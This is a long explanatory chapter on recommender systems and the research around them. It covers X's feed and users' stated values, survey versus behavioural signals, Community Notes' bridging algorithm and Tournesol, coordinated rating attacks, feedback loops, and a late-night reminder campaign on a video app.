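Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, asked 715 American X users in September and October 2024 about their values rather than about individual posts. They used a standard psychological scale of 19 values, including caring, tradition and hedonism, and had a language model label the values that posts expressed. They then examined which posts from the accounts each person followed were more likely to appear in X's "For You" feed.

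People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 would mean the same order of values. The posts that X amplified had a slight negative correlation with people's values, at −0.15. The feed promoted posts expressing obedience to rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts expressing caring and concern for others.

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
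|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A second study again found a clear mismatch for Democrats (−0.20), but a small positive match for Republicans (0.04). The results suggest that the feed conflicted with Democrats' stated values and had little relation to Republicans'.

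Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. People often reply to argue, and Twitter's 2023 documentation gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. In the weights X released in August 2026, a reply still had ten times the weight of a like, though replies are much rarer. The direct evidence is thin. The researchers had 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. They acknowledge that they haven't tested the cause. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, a summary for general readers, goes too far in saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies, matched people's values.

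Some support comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded to the study by saying that predicting replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). Bier said that X had recently multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts and that this had cut ragebait roughly tenfold.

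A platform could instead ask people which values they want in their feeds. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave users a slider for each of the 19 values and reordered their feeds to match. The new ranking and the engagement ranking put only about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order, barely more than chance. This shows that the two rankings differ, but not that people would prefer the new one over months of use, since a post can express a value someone holds and still be dull. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds ranked by values could also become echo chambers.

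### How reliable are the answers?

Changing a single word in a survey question can produce conflicting answers about the same item. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they would "actually" want to read various news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained one recommender on each set of answers and tested both on new participants. The two recommenders would have suggested different articles to 2,504 of them. The "actual" recommender was more likely to suggest an article about a paternity scandal, while the "ideal" one was more likely to suggest personal finance tips.

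| Response | "Actually" | "Ideally" |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Both recommenders learned from stated preferences, so the conflict between the scandal and the finance tips also exists within people's answers. A platform would choose the first recommender if it surveyed readers about enjoyment and the second if it asked about time well spent. The paper's title favors the second recommender. Its finding about future use is based on what people said after reading one article, so it is weak evidence that "ideal" recommendations would bring them back.

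The answer options also affect how informative ratings are. On most marketplaces, ratings cluster at the top of the scale, which makes good sellers hard to distinguish from mediocre ones. Suppose 95% of buyers approve of an excellent seller and 90% approve of a mediocre one. At the error rates usual for an A/B test, a site would need about 430 ratings of each seller to tell them apart. If a stricter scale lowered those figures to 70% and 40%, about 40 ratings of each would be enough. Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems*, cite a randomised trial on an online labour market that replaced numbers with mostly positive adjectives. Ratings became less inflated and more informative, presumably because clients could express less enthusiasm without being rude.

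Shahout and colleagues studied a different remedy at Piki, a music app that plays 30-second clips and requires a rating of "dislike", "like" or "super-like" before the next song. Some people had been liking every song. In February 2021 Piki began delaying the buttons, unlocking "dislike" after 3 seconds, "like" after 6 and "super-like" after 12. Ratings became more negative, and fewer people liked every song. Before the change, a listener's average rating of other songs predicted their next rating about four times as strongly as other people's opinion of the song did. Afterwards, the ratio fell to about two and a half.

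Piki then ran a randomised trial in which "like" unlocked after 3, 6 or 9 seconds. The longer delay reduced likes, but people switched to super-likes, apparently because 3 more seconds hardly mattered after waiting 9. The trial therefore shows that delays change ratings, but not that a longer delay makes people more critical. The evidence for that comes from the before-and-after comparison, which covers different sets of users. Payment may also explain the extra dislikes, because Piki paid some users small sums for rating, and tapping "dislike" was the fastest way to reach the next song.

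People also rate the same item differently at different times. If a rating is a settled opinion plus a random error, even a perfect model of the person's taste can't predict the error. Researchers call this limit the magic barrier, and they can estimate it by having people rate the same items twice. If the two ratings differ with a standard deviation of 0.7 stars, each contains a typical error of 0.7/√2, or about 0.5 stars, and no recommender can predict ratings more accurately than that. Few studies collect repeat ratings, but Yahoo!'s listeners were generally consistent when they rated a song a second time.

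Netflix replaced star ratings with a thumbs-up and thumbs-down in 2017, as announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*. According to a statement quoted by Tubefilter (2017), many members were confused about what the stars did, because on shopping and review sites they show an average of everyone's opinions. In tests, thumbs brought in three times as many ratings as stars. A thumbs-up carries less information than a star rating, since it does not distinguish a favourite film from a tolerable one, but for most recommenders the shortage of ratings is the bigger problem.

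Netflix had also noticed that some members gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, yet watched the silly films more often. These members may have rated the films as they thought they should, or they may have honestly believed the documentaries were better but still wanted a comedy after work. Star ratings alone don't show which explanation is right.

The same suspicion applies to the Twitter audit, since participants may not have wanted to admit they enjoyed angry political tweets. But people trying to sound respectable would presumably also have rejected attacks on their opponents, and those attacks remained when tweets were ranked by stated preference.

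### The case for behaviour

Behaviour is far more plentiful than survey answers, and some of it takes time or money to fake. Someone can give a two-hour film five stars in a second, but watching it takes two hours. This is a good reason to trust purchases and long viewing, but a poor reason to trust likes, which take no more effort than a survey answer. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* that people sometimes click, like or hide items to influence what the system will recommend next. Even behaviour can therefore be a way of telling the system what to show.

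Behaviour also reflects trade-offs. Someone who opens a video gives up the other videos on the screen and everything else they could be doing. A participant in the Twitter audit could say yes to every tweet without giving up anything. Surveys therefore tend not to show how much people want one item compared with another.

Many people would also resent a platform that treated their choices as mistakes. Khambatta and colleagues' participants chose the "actual" recommendations more often and enjoyed them more. A company that replaced those articles with personal finance tips would be holding people to their ambitions, which may be too strict when they want to relax. But the company also chooses which items to show people, so it can't treat what they pick as purely their own decision.

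### Using both

Surveys and behavioural data have different errors, so a platform can use each to correct the other. Suppose clicks overstate the value of celebrity gossip by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Averaging a million clicks would remove nearly all the random error but not the 0.3-point bias. If survey answers had a standard deviation of one point, 100 of them would give an average accurate to within about 0.2 points, provided the question was sound. A small survey can therefore reveal a bias in a huge set of clicks, but the platform still needs behavioural data to predict how one person will react to a new video.

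Kleinberg and colleagues propose using surveys to find out when engagement is a good guide to what people want. If people report less satisfaction after longer sessions, the content is probably hard to stop viewing, and the platform should rely less on engagement. The platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. A user who wanted 5 items and viewed 9 saw 4 more than intended, which gives p = 0.8 in the model. Reducing the gap between intended and actual use would be a poor goal in itself, because the gap is zero for anyone who never opens the app.

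Zou and colleagues have tested a similar approach. They surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864 about what they call tolerance, which is carrying on with an item after realising that they don't want it. They used the answers to identify behaviour that suggests tolerance, such as clicking on a product without buying it or watching only a little of a video. They then trained the recommender on a video platform with millions of users to stop treating this behaviour as full interest. Next-day retention rose by 0.67% in the best of several deployments, which is a large gain for a change that mainly involved relabelling data the platform already had.

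## Can ratings from people who disagree be combined fairly?

A personalised feed can cope with a lot of disagreement by showing each person something different, but that isn't possible when some people's ratings determine what everyone sees. For example, when volunteers rate a correction to a misleading post, the platform must either show the correction to everyone or leave it out. It therefore needs a rule for combining the ratings, and the most obvious rule, taking the average, favours the larger group.

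Suppose 80% of raters belong to one group and 20% to another:

| | Approval in the larger group | Approval in the smaller group | Average over all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 90% | 10% | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74% |
| Item B | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A has the higher average rating, although nine in ten members of the smaller group reject it. The larger group's favourite wins whenever that group makes up more than 62.5% of raters. Correcting for non-response would not help, because this can happen even when the raters represent the population perfectly.

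Bridging-based ranking favours items approved by people who usually disagree with each other. A simple version scores each item by its approval in the group that likes it less, so B wins by 60 to 10. This rule is crude because it would prefer an item liked by 55% of each group to one liked by everybody in one group and half of the other. It also requires the platform to know who belongs to which group.

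### How Community Notes works

X's Community Notes infers the groups from the ratings. Twitter began testing it in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if it scores well enough. At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", which a large or well-organised group could arrange. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the method Twitter adopted instead.

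It starts with a table that has a row for every rater and a column for every note. A cell contains 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". Nearly all the cells are empty, because each person rates only a tiny fraction of the notes. The model then tries to reproduce the filled cells with a formula:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i(rater) is how generous this rater is. The two f's are factors, which place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, i(note), is the approval left over after the model has accounted for generosity and viewpoint. The model is given no data on anyone's politics. It fits all these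 numbers together to minimize its prediction errors, so people who rate the same notes alike end up with similar factors.

Items A and B show how this differs from an average. Suppose the larger group has a factor of +1, the smaller group has a factor of −1, and μ + i(rater) is 0.15 for everyone. For A, the model must satisfy 0.15 + i + f = 0.9 for the larger group and 0.15 + i − f = 0.1 for the smaller group. For B, both sums must equal 0.6.

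| | Note's factor | Note's intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Item B | 0 | 0.45 |

X requires an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, so it would publish B but not A. The intercepts and factors of A and B fit both groups exactly, so they would be the same if the groups were equal in size.

In practice the model also pays a penalty for large numbers, and the penalty is five times heavier on intercepts than on factors. It therefore explains as much as it can by viewpoint before crediting a note with general appeal. The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that it acts like about nine extra ratings of zero:

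intercept = average leftover approval × k / (k + 9)

where k is the number of ratings. With an average leftover of 0.45, item B would need about 72 ratings to reach 0.40. A note with an average of 0.60 would need 18. The formula has an odd side effect. If someone who calls most notes helpful, with a baseline of 0.7, marks a note "helpful", the leftover is only 0.3. That pulls the note's average down if it is near the threshold, so a favourable rating can stop X from publishing the note.

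The 2022 version ran the model twice. Before the second run, it dropped raters who had matched fewer than 66% of the first run's provisional results, as well as people who had written poorly rated notes. X now repeats the calculation every hour, and a note's status can change until the note is two weeks old. X publishes the code and data, and *Request a Note* (2025), by outside researchers, reproduced 99.7% of the system's decisions. Few recommender systems are this open, which is why so much of the evidence on bridging comes from this one program.

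### Accurate notes that few people see

The notes that X publishes are mostly accurate, as far as anyone has checked. Medical professionals judged 98% of its notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, according to research that Laprevotte cites. There is also evidence that ordinary people can judge accuracy. Jennifer Allen and colleagues found that small, politically balanced groups of laypeople could predict whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true, although the fact-checkers often disagreed with one another.

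Twitter's own surveys suggest that bridging picks more persuasive notes than a supermajority vote does. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by supermajority. However, Twitter used this survey to choose among several methods, which tends to make the winner look better than it is. In a second survey, in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, though that survey also included notes that had scored too low for publication. Republicans found notes chosen by bridging about 10 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats about 3 points. This narrowed the gap between the parties, but nearly 80% of Democrats still found the selected notes helpful, against close to half of Republicans. In a live experiment, people who saw notes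 on posts were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet them.

The weakness is that few notes are published. Of the 857,256 notes that volunteers and their software wrote between 10 November 2025 and 30 August 2026, X published 91,670, or 10.7%. Meta, which uses a version of X's algorithm, reported in September 2025 that it had published about 6% of its notes. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, cites a finding that when an accurate note was proposed for a misleading post on X, users never saw the note in 74% of cases. It also cites an analysis of five prominent accounts that spread falsehoods during the 2024 Southport riots. Of the 1,060 posts those accounts published at the height of the riots, one received a note.

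Notes also arrive late. In a study of notes from 2021 to early 2025, they appeared an average of 26 hours after the post. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a note cuts reposts by about half if it appears within 12 hours, but by less than 10% after about 48 hours.

Much of this problem comes from a shortage of ratings rather than political deadlock. Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that had passed every other check in the main model but had too low an intercept. A third of them had enough approval per rating and needed only more ratings of the same kind. Many will never get them, since among the notes at least six months old, 69% had received no further ratings from established raters after the third day. X has let AI programs write notes since July 2025, which adds to the backlog because people still do the rating.

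In November 2025 X added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. According to a comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), it did so after public criticism that notes were too slow. The 10.7% figure dates from after this change. Laprevotte proposes going further by publishing any note whose support is at least as strong as that of five notes X has already published. The strength of support is judged on eight measures, including support and opposition from each side and the number of raters on each side. On past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, an increase of 39%.

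Laprevotte checked the quality of the extra notes using ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random, which avoids the bias of people choosing what to rate. These people rated the extra notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for all the notes X published, a modest loss of quality for a large gain in coverage. But the test could not show how people would have reacted to the extra notes, or how much faster manipulators would have adapted.

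### Comparing videos on Tournesol

Tournesol, a project run by a Swiss association, uses volunteers to judge what a recommender should promote. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) explain in *Tournesol* that a contributor picks two YouTube videos and moves a slider towards the one they think more people should see. Contributors can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, including whether they are reliable, clear, entertaining or likely to encourage better habits. The founders chose comparisons over star ratings because people use scales differently. With star ratings, a mathematics video rated by exacting reviewers could score below a sloppy video rated by lenient ones.

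Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022), in *Solidago*, describe how Tournesol turns comparisons into scores. It first gives each contributor their own score for every video they have compared, using a relative of the method that rates chess players. If d is the difference between two videos' scores, the model expects the slider, which runs to 10 in each direction, to stop at:

expected position = 10 × (coth d − 1/d)

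where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. A difference of 1 predicts a position of about 3.1 towards the better video, and a difference of 3 predicts about 6.7. The fitting procedure finds the scores that best match all of a contributor's sliders.

Next, Tournesol decides how much each contributor counts. People with an email address from an institution that is unlikely to create fake accounts, such as the World Health Organization, start with a trust score of 1. They can pass on a little trust by vouching for others. If they vouch for one person, that person gets 0.13, and if they vouch for 15, each gets 0.04. The total trust that comes from one person's vouches, directly or through a chain of other people, can't exceed four times that person's own. People without trust still get a small vote. If 20 fully trusted people and 100 untrusted ones publicly rate the same video, each untrusted vote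 counts for 0.04, so the 100 together have the weight of four trusted people.

When Tournesol combines the individual scores in its last step, a contributor with a full vote can move a video's final score by at most 10 points on a scale from −100 to 100, however extreme their opinion. Tournesol also aims for the 20th percentile of opinions rather than the middle, which favours videos that few people dislike over videos that half of contributors love and half detest. Unlike Community Notes, it does not infer who disagrees with whom, so how well it protects a minority depends on the minority's size. If 30% of the votes are hostile to a video, the 20th percentile falls among them, but if only 10% are, it falls among the supporters' votes and the objectors have little effect.

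By September 2024, more than 10,000 people had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos. These contributors are unlikely to resemble YouTube's audience. Tournesol's founders acknowledge that relying on trusted email domains excludes most potential contributors, and their examples are the domains of a Swiss university, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders. Vouching lets more people in, but people tend to vouch for people they know. The 100 most active contributors with enough trust also set the scale to which Tournesol converts everyone else's scores. Limiting each person's influence protects the result from cheats, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises when honest contributors mostly share an outlook.

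### Do people cheat when their ratings matter?

People who know that their ratings affect others have a reason to exaggerate, but experiments with ratings of news outlets suggest that most don't. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) asked laypeople to rate the quality of news sources, and according to Wojcik and colleagues, raters on both sides of politics agreed. Ziv Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020) then told raters that their answers might influence the ranking of social media feeds, and the two sides still agreed.

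This is encouraging, but being told that an answer might matter is only a weak temptation to slant it. The raters were online survey workers who had not been organised by a campaign and had no particular story to defend. People also find it easier to be fair about a whole newspaper than about a post that insults their party. On Community Notes, where ratings have real consequences, contributors challenge posts by political opponents more often and rate notes by their own side as more helpful. A platform using such ratings should therefore expect partisanship, and bridging is a way to get useful results despite it.

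Cunningham and colleagues describe an internal Facebook study from 2020 that found similar value in approval across political lines. Comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of "much higher quality" than those that drew it from one side. The signs of quality included less engagement with bullying and more helpful and respectful language. Several other platforms have built measures of this kind. The finding matters for recommenders because Facebook used ordinary engagement, which is plentiful, rather than special ratings. But the study's signs of quality concern manners more than truth.

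### Coordinated voting

Organised groups are a bigger danger than individual exaggeration. A bridging rule makes it hard for one faction to promote a note alone, but it gives each side something close to a veto. In simulations that Laprevotte and the Oversight Board both cite, a coordinated group of 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes it targeted. A group can also try to fake agreement. Because the model infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, some members can rate like the other side for a while and then support the same note as the rest of the group.

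*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), several of whose authors helped design Birdwatch, lists X's extra defences. X looks for cliques of accounts that rate together, tries to predict which notes will lose their status, and briefly holds back provisionally successful notes to collect more ratings. Meta makes contributors verify a phone number or set up two-factor authentication, and admits them at random from a waiting list. It told the Oversight Board that it had detected no coordinated manipulation so far, but it could have missed some.

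Making publication easier changes which attacks succeed. Laprevotte tested attacks on the existing system and on the same system with the new rule added:

| Attack | Existing system | With the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| One established account suppresses a target note | 24.4% | 5.6% |
| Five accounts promote a target note | 4.0% | 17.7% |

Which system is safer depends on whether it does more harm to suppress a true note or to publish a false one. For corrections, there is a good case for accepting more suppressed true notes. Readers who don't see a note are no worse off than on a platform with no notes, while a false note appears to have the approval of both sides.

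### Blandness

A more common complaint is that requiring agreement favours notes on trivial subjects. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 7.4% about elections, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. The words most typical of published notes with broad appeal included "giveaway" and "airdrop", both common in cryptocurrency fraud. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue told the Oversight Board that roughly half of notes concerned "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle.

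These notes are still useful, since fraud costs people money. The low rates on political subjects may also mean more of the proposed notes are bad, since partisans write many of them. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71% of notes were on the author's own side of the main political division. The complaint would be more serious if a platform ranked its whole feed by approval across groups. A post that everyone finds mildly pleasant would then rank above an important investigation that angers one party. A platform can limit this by making bridging one term in the ranking score, alongside predictions about the individual viewer. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested several feeds that promote bridging content, one of which replaced only political and social posts.

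### Minorities who are right

Agreement is also a poor test of truth when most people are mistaken. A community may reject an accurate note for years, and a bridging rule will leave it unpublished. Punishing people for disagreeing could make this worse, because dissenters may stop giving their real opinions.

Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs of this after September 2022, when Twitter began basing contributors' permission to write notes on how often their ratings matched the final result. The share of raters on the minority side of the scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Existing raters shifted more than newcomers. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and their political alignment with the notes fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

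The shift could mean that people had begun to vote for the likely winner or, as we would hope, that they had begun to judge notes on their merits. Elon Musk also bought Twitter within weeks of the change, and the company and its users changed in many other ways. The study gives good reason to worry about rewarding conformity, but it doesn't prove that the reward caused the shift.

As a remedy, it proposes giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable once the model accounts for their viewpoint and generosity, whether or not they agree with the majority. In tests, this weighting predicted ratings better than the existing method. It would protect a consistent dissenter, but a group of accounts that always followed the same party line might look just as consistent.

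Bridging can also fail a minority by publishing notes that demean it. The Oversight Board warns that a shared prejudice against a third group can serve as the "bridge" between two large groups that disagree about almost everything else. Suppose two groups each make up 45% of raters and a third makes up 10%. A note that demeans the third group wins approval from 80% of each large group and 5% of the small one. The model places the two large groups at opposite ends of its scale and gives the note a high intercept because both approve of it. A consortium of South Asian organisations gave the Board some evidence of majorities dominating notes in India. The Board considered the evidence limited but the risk plausible.

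### Which disagreement counts?

That failure occurs because the model measures only one division, whichever best explains the ratings. An expert told the Board that in a country divided between liberals and conservatives, the model could learn a division over a soccer star if contributors' ratings reflected that. X would then publish notes that both sets of fans liked, even if all of those fans were conservatives.

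Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one division is enough by refitting the model to 212.9 million ratings. The main scale matched left and right fairly well. They then hid some ratings and measured how well models with different numbers of scales predicted them, on a rating scale from 0 to 1:

| Scales of viewpoint | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

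Adding a second scale clearly helps, but a third makes little difference. In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues found little benefit from a second scale, but they had only about 124,000 ratings and expected to add scales as the data grew. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second scale as trust in institutions, because notes about vaccines and the war in Ukraine lie furthest from its centre. In a separate test, they estimated raters' positions without using notes on those two subjects. Positions on the second scale still improved predictions of how people would rate notes about vaccines and the war, so the scale reflects more than the topic. It is less certain that it measures trust in institutions.

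This division affects what X publishes. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly split left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that divided people most on it. Adding the second scale to the model would not get these divisive notes published under the present rule. Their intercepts were low with two scales as well, because many people did not find them helpful.

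A small community may have too few raters, whatever scale is used. X published 7.8% of Greek-language notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes in the data. The Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall. After adjusting for the number of ratings, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.7%, so Greek notes mainly need more raters.

Experts told the Oversight Board that a bridging algorithm could technically use several divisions at once. Someone would still have to decide how to combine them. Requiring agreement across both of the divisions that Andreou and Sirivianos found would be stricter than the current rule, and X already publishes only about one note in ten. Accepting agreement across either one would allow more vaccine notes that both parties support but people who distrust health agencies reject. Those people may most need the correction, but they are also the least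 likely to see the result as fair.

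## What happens when a recommender learns from choices it shaped?

Suppose half of all viewers would like video A, and half would like video B. A new platform shows each video to four people. By luck, three people like A and only one likes B. If the system always shows the video with the better record, it will probably never show B again. Further views pull A's estimate down from 75% towards its true 50%, but B's stays at 25% because no one sees it. The system would show B again only if A's estimate fell below 25%, which would take something like nine dislikes in a row.

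The system corrects its overestimates because it keeps showing the items it overrates, but it can't correct its underestimates. Viewers lose nothing in this example because the videos are equally good. But if 60% of viewers would like B, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that A was ahead after four views each, and the system would then keep showing the worse video.

This is a simple feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour trains the next recommendations. Several such loops can run at once:

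- The system collects no data on items it doesn't show, as with video B.
- The system recommends popular items more, which makes them more popular still. Popularity bias is the tendency to over-recommend items that already have many interactions.
- People see an item's score before they rate it and move their own rating towards it.
- People's tastes change in response to what they see, so the system ends up predicting tastes it helped to form.

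These loops need different remedies. Showing B to more people would supply the missing data, but it would not stop people from copying a displayed score.

### Training on a narrowed record

Researchers often study feedback loops by simulation, because they can then specify how much each person would enjoy every item, which no platform knows. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users. At each step, ten new items appear, and each user picks one item they haven't picked before. Users' tastes never change, and they can foresee, on average, 98% of the value they would get from an item. But they favour items near the top of the list, so an item in tenth place has 16% of the pull it would have in first place.

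The researchers tested four ordinary recommenders. One ranked items by popularity, one by their attributes, one by the choices of the user's friends, and one by patterns in everyone's past choices. For comparison, they also tested one that ordered items at random and an ideal one that was given everyone's tastes.

To measure how alike people's choices became, the researchers paired each user with the person the recommender considered most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. Two people who had each chosen 50 items, 25 of them the same, would score 25/75, or a third. People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the researchers compared each score with the overlap under the ideal recommender.

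When a recommender trained only once, the choices of pairs of users overlapped slightly more than was ideal, then drifted back to the ideal level. When it retrained at every step on choices it had influenced, the overlap rose above the ideal level and kept rising. This happened with all four ordinary recommenders and didn't increase users' enjoyment. The users who lost most compared with the ideal were generally those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'.

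Because the simulated users' tastes were fixed, the extra similarity must have come from the recommendations and the data they produced. The size of the effect is less informative about real platforms, because simulated users have to pick something at every step, whereas real people can leave a poor feed or search for what they want.

The same loop can mislead researchers who test recommenders on old data. Many of them use MovieLens ratings, which come from people who were already using a recommender. *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) reports critics' warnings that the rated films may be mostly ones the site's own algorithms promoted. Chaney and colleagues point out that a new method can then score well by resembling the old one. A better method that recommends different films may get no credit for them.

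### Popularity and displayed scores

Popularity can reinforce itself even when everyone judges quality correctly. Suppose two equally good videos start with one view each, and the platform shows each new visitor one of them, with a probability equal to its share of the views so far. After many visitors, each video's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. In one run out of five, one of the videos ends up with more than 90% of the views.

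Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts found something similar among real people in their 2006 Music Lab experiment. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw no download counts. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where visitors could see how often people in the same world had downloaded each song. The hits were bigger in these worlds and differed from one world to another. Quality still mattered, because the songs that did best without download counts rarely did badly in these worlds, and the worst rarely did well. How well the songs in between did depended much more on chance.

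Displayed scores also affect what people say they like. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, showed people a predicted rating while they were rating an item. People tended to rate towards the prediction, whether or not it was accurate. If the system predicts four stars for a film that someone would have given three, and they enter three and a half, the prediction looks more accurate than it was, and part of the error enters the training data. Users could at least detect systems that manipulated the predictions. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, note that seeing a recommendation can distort ratings even when people have tried the item first.

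A single early vote can have a lasting effect. In a 2013 experiment on a news discussion site, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen new comments one false vote, either up or down. A false up-vote raised a comment's final score by 25% on average. False down-votes had no lasting effect because other readers responded by voting those comments up. Readers could do this only because they still saw the comments, so the effect of the false down-votes might have lasted too if a recommender had stopped showing comments with low scores.

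### When interests themselves move

Chaney and colleagues assumed that tastes stay the same. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, assumed that they move. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number, μ, which can be positive or negative and has no upper or lower limit. When the system shows the item, the user clicks with probability:

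P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^−μ)

A click then changes μ by a small amount, δ, and ignoring the item changes it by −δ. Suppose δ is 0.01. Someone with an interest of 1 clicks 73% of the time, so their interest at first rises by an average of 0.0046 per showing. After about 160 showings it reaches roughly 2, and they click 88% of the time. Someone who starts at −1 tends to move just as far in the opposite direction.

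The researchers prove that interest in an item will grow or fall without limit if the system keeps showing it forever and certain other conditions hold. No single showing may change interest by more than a fixed amount. Once interest is high enough, it must tend to rise by at least some minimum amount per showing, and once it is low enough, it must tend to fall by at least that much. Under looser conditions, they prove a weaker result, in which interest eventually passes any limit but may come back. We can learn little about real people from either result, because no one watches forever.

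The runaway depends on the assumption that exposure reinforces interest. If people tire of things they see often, high interest tends to fall instead. In a simpler version of the model, each showing changes interest by kμ + b. Interest then grows without limit if k is positive but settles at −b/k if k is between −2 and 0. The simulation draws δ at random from −0.01 to 0.01, so for about half the items a click makes the user less interested. Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item goes to an extreme, but under their own conditions this follows only where δ is positive.

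The simulation had one user and 100 items, with five items recommended at each of 5,000 steps. The user's interests changed fastest under a recommender that always showed the items with the highest δ, and second fastest under one that knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the five items that interested them most. Interests changed more slowly under two recommenders that had to learn by experiment, and slowest under random recommendations. All the recommenders except the random one soon narrowed to five items.

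A recommender that predicts people's tastes perfectly is the ideal in one simulation and close to the worst in the other. The simulations disagree because they make different assumptions about whether tastes change, and neither tests its assumption. More accurate predictions would help with missing data, but if exposure reinforces interest, they could speed up the narrowing.

### A campaign to send people to bed

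A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video apps shows that a small change can have lasting effects on a live system. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a campaign that ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The app randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. When one of these users watched between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a constant to the reminder videos' ranking scores until one appeared in that user's feed.

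The researchers compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 from the rest. About 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group and total use was 2.18% higher. Averages by week show how long the effects lasted:

| Difference from the control group | Campaign week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
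|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | Not detectable |

The rise in late-night use is well established, but the later rise in total use is less certain because the low end of the margin of error in those weeks is just above zero or slightly below it.

Most of the campaign group never saw a reminder, so the effect on those who did must have been larger than the group's average. Luo and colleagues estimate that a reminder raised total use by 13.5% and late-night use by 93%. The 93% is relative to the average user's late-night use, and about a third of the sample never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week. The people who saw reminders were night-time viewers who already used the app more at those hours, so their own late-night use must have risen by less than 93%.

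The researchers call their explanation forced exploration. They argue that before the campaign, the system underestimated how much some users would enjoy celebrity videos. It showed them few, so it got little evidence that it was wrong, as happened with video B. The campaign showed these users a celebrity, they responded well, and the system learned to recommend more videos of that kind, which it continued to do after the campaign ended.

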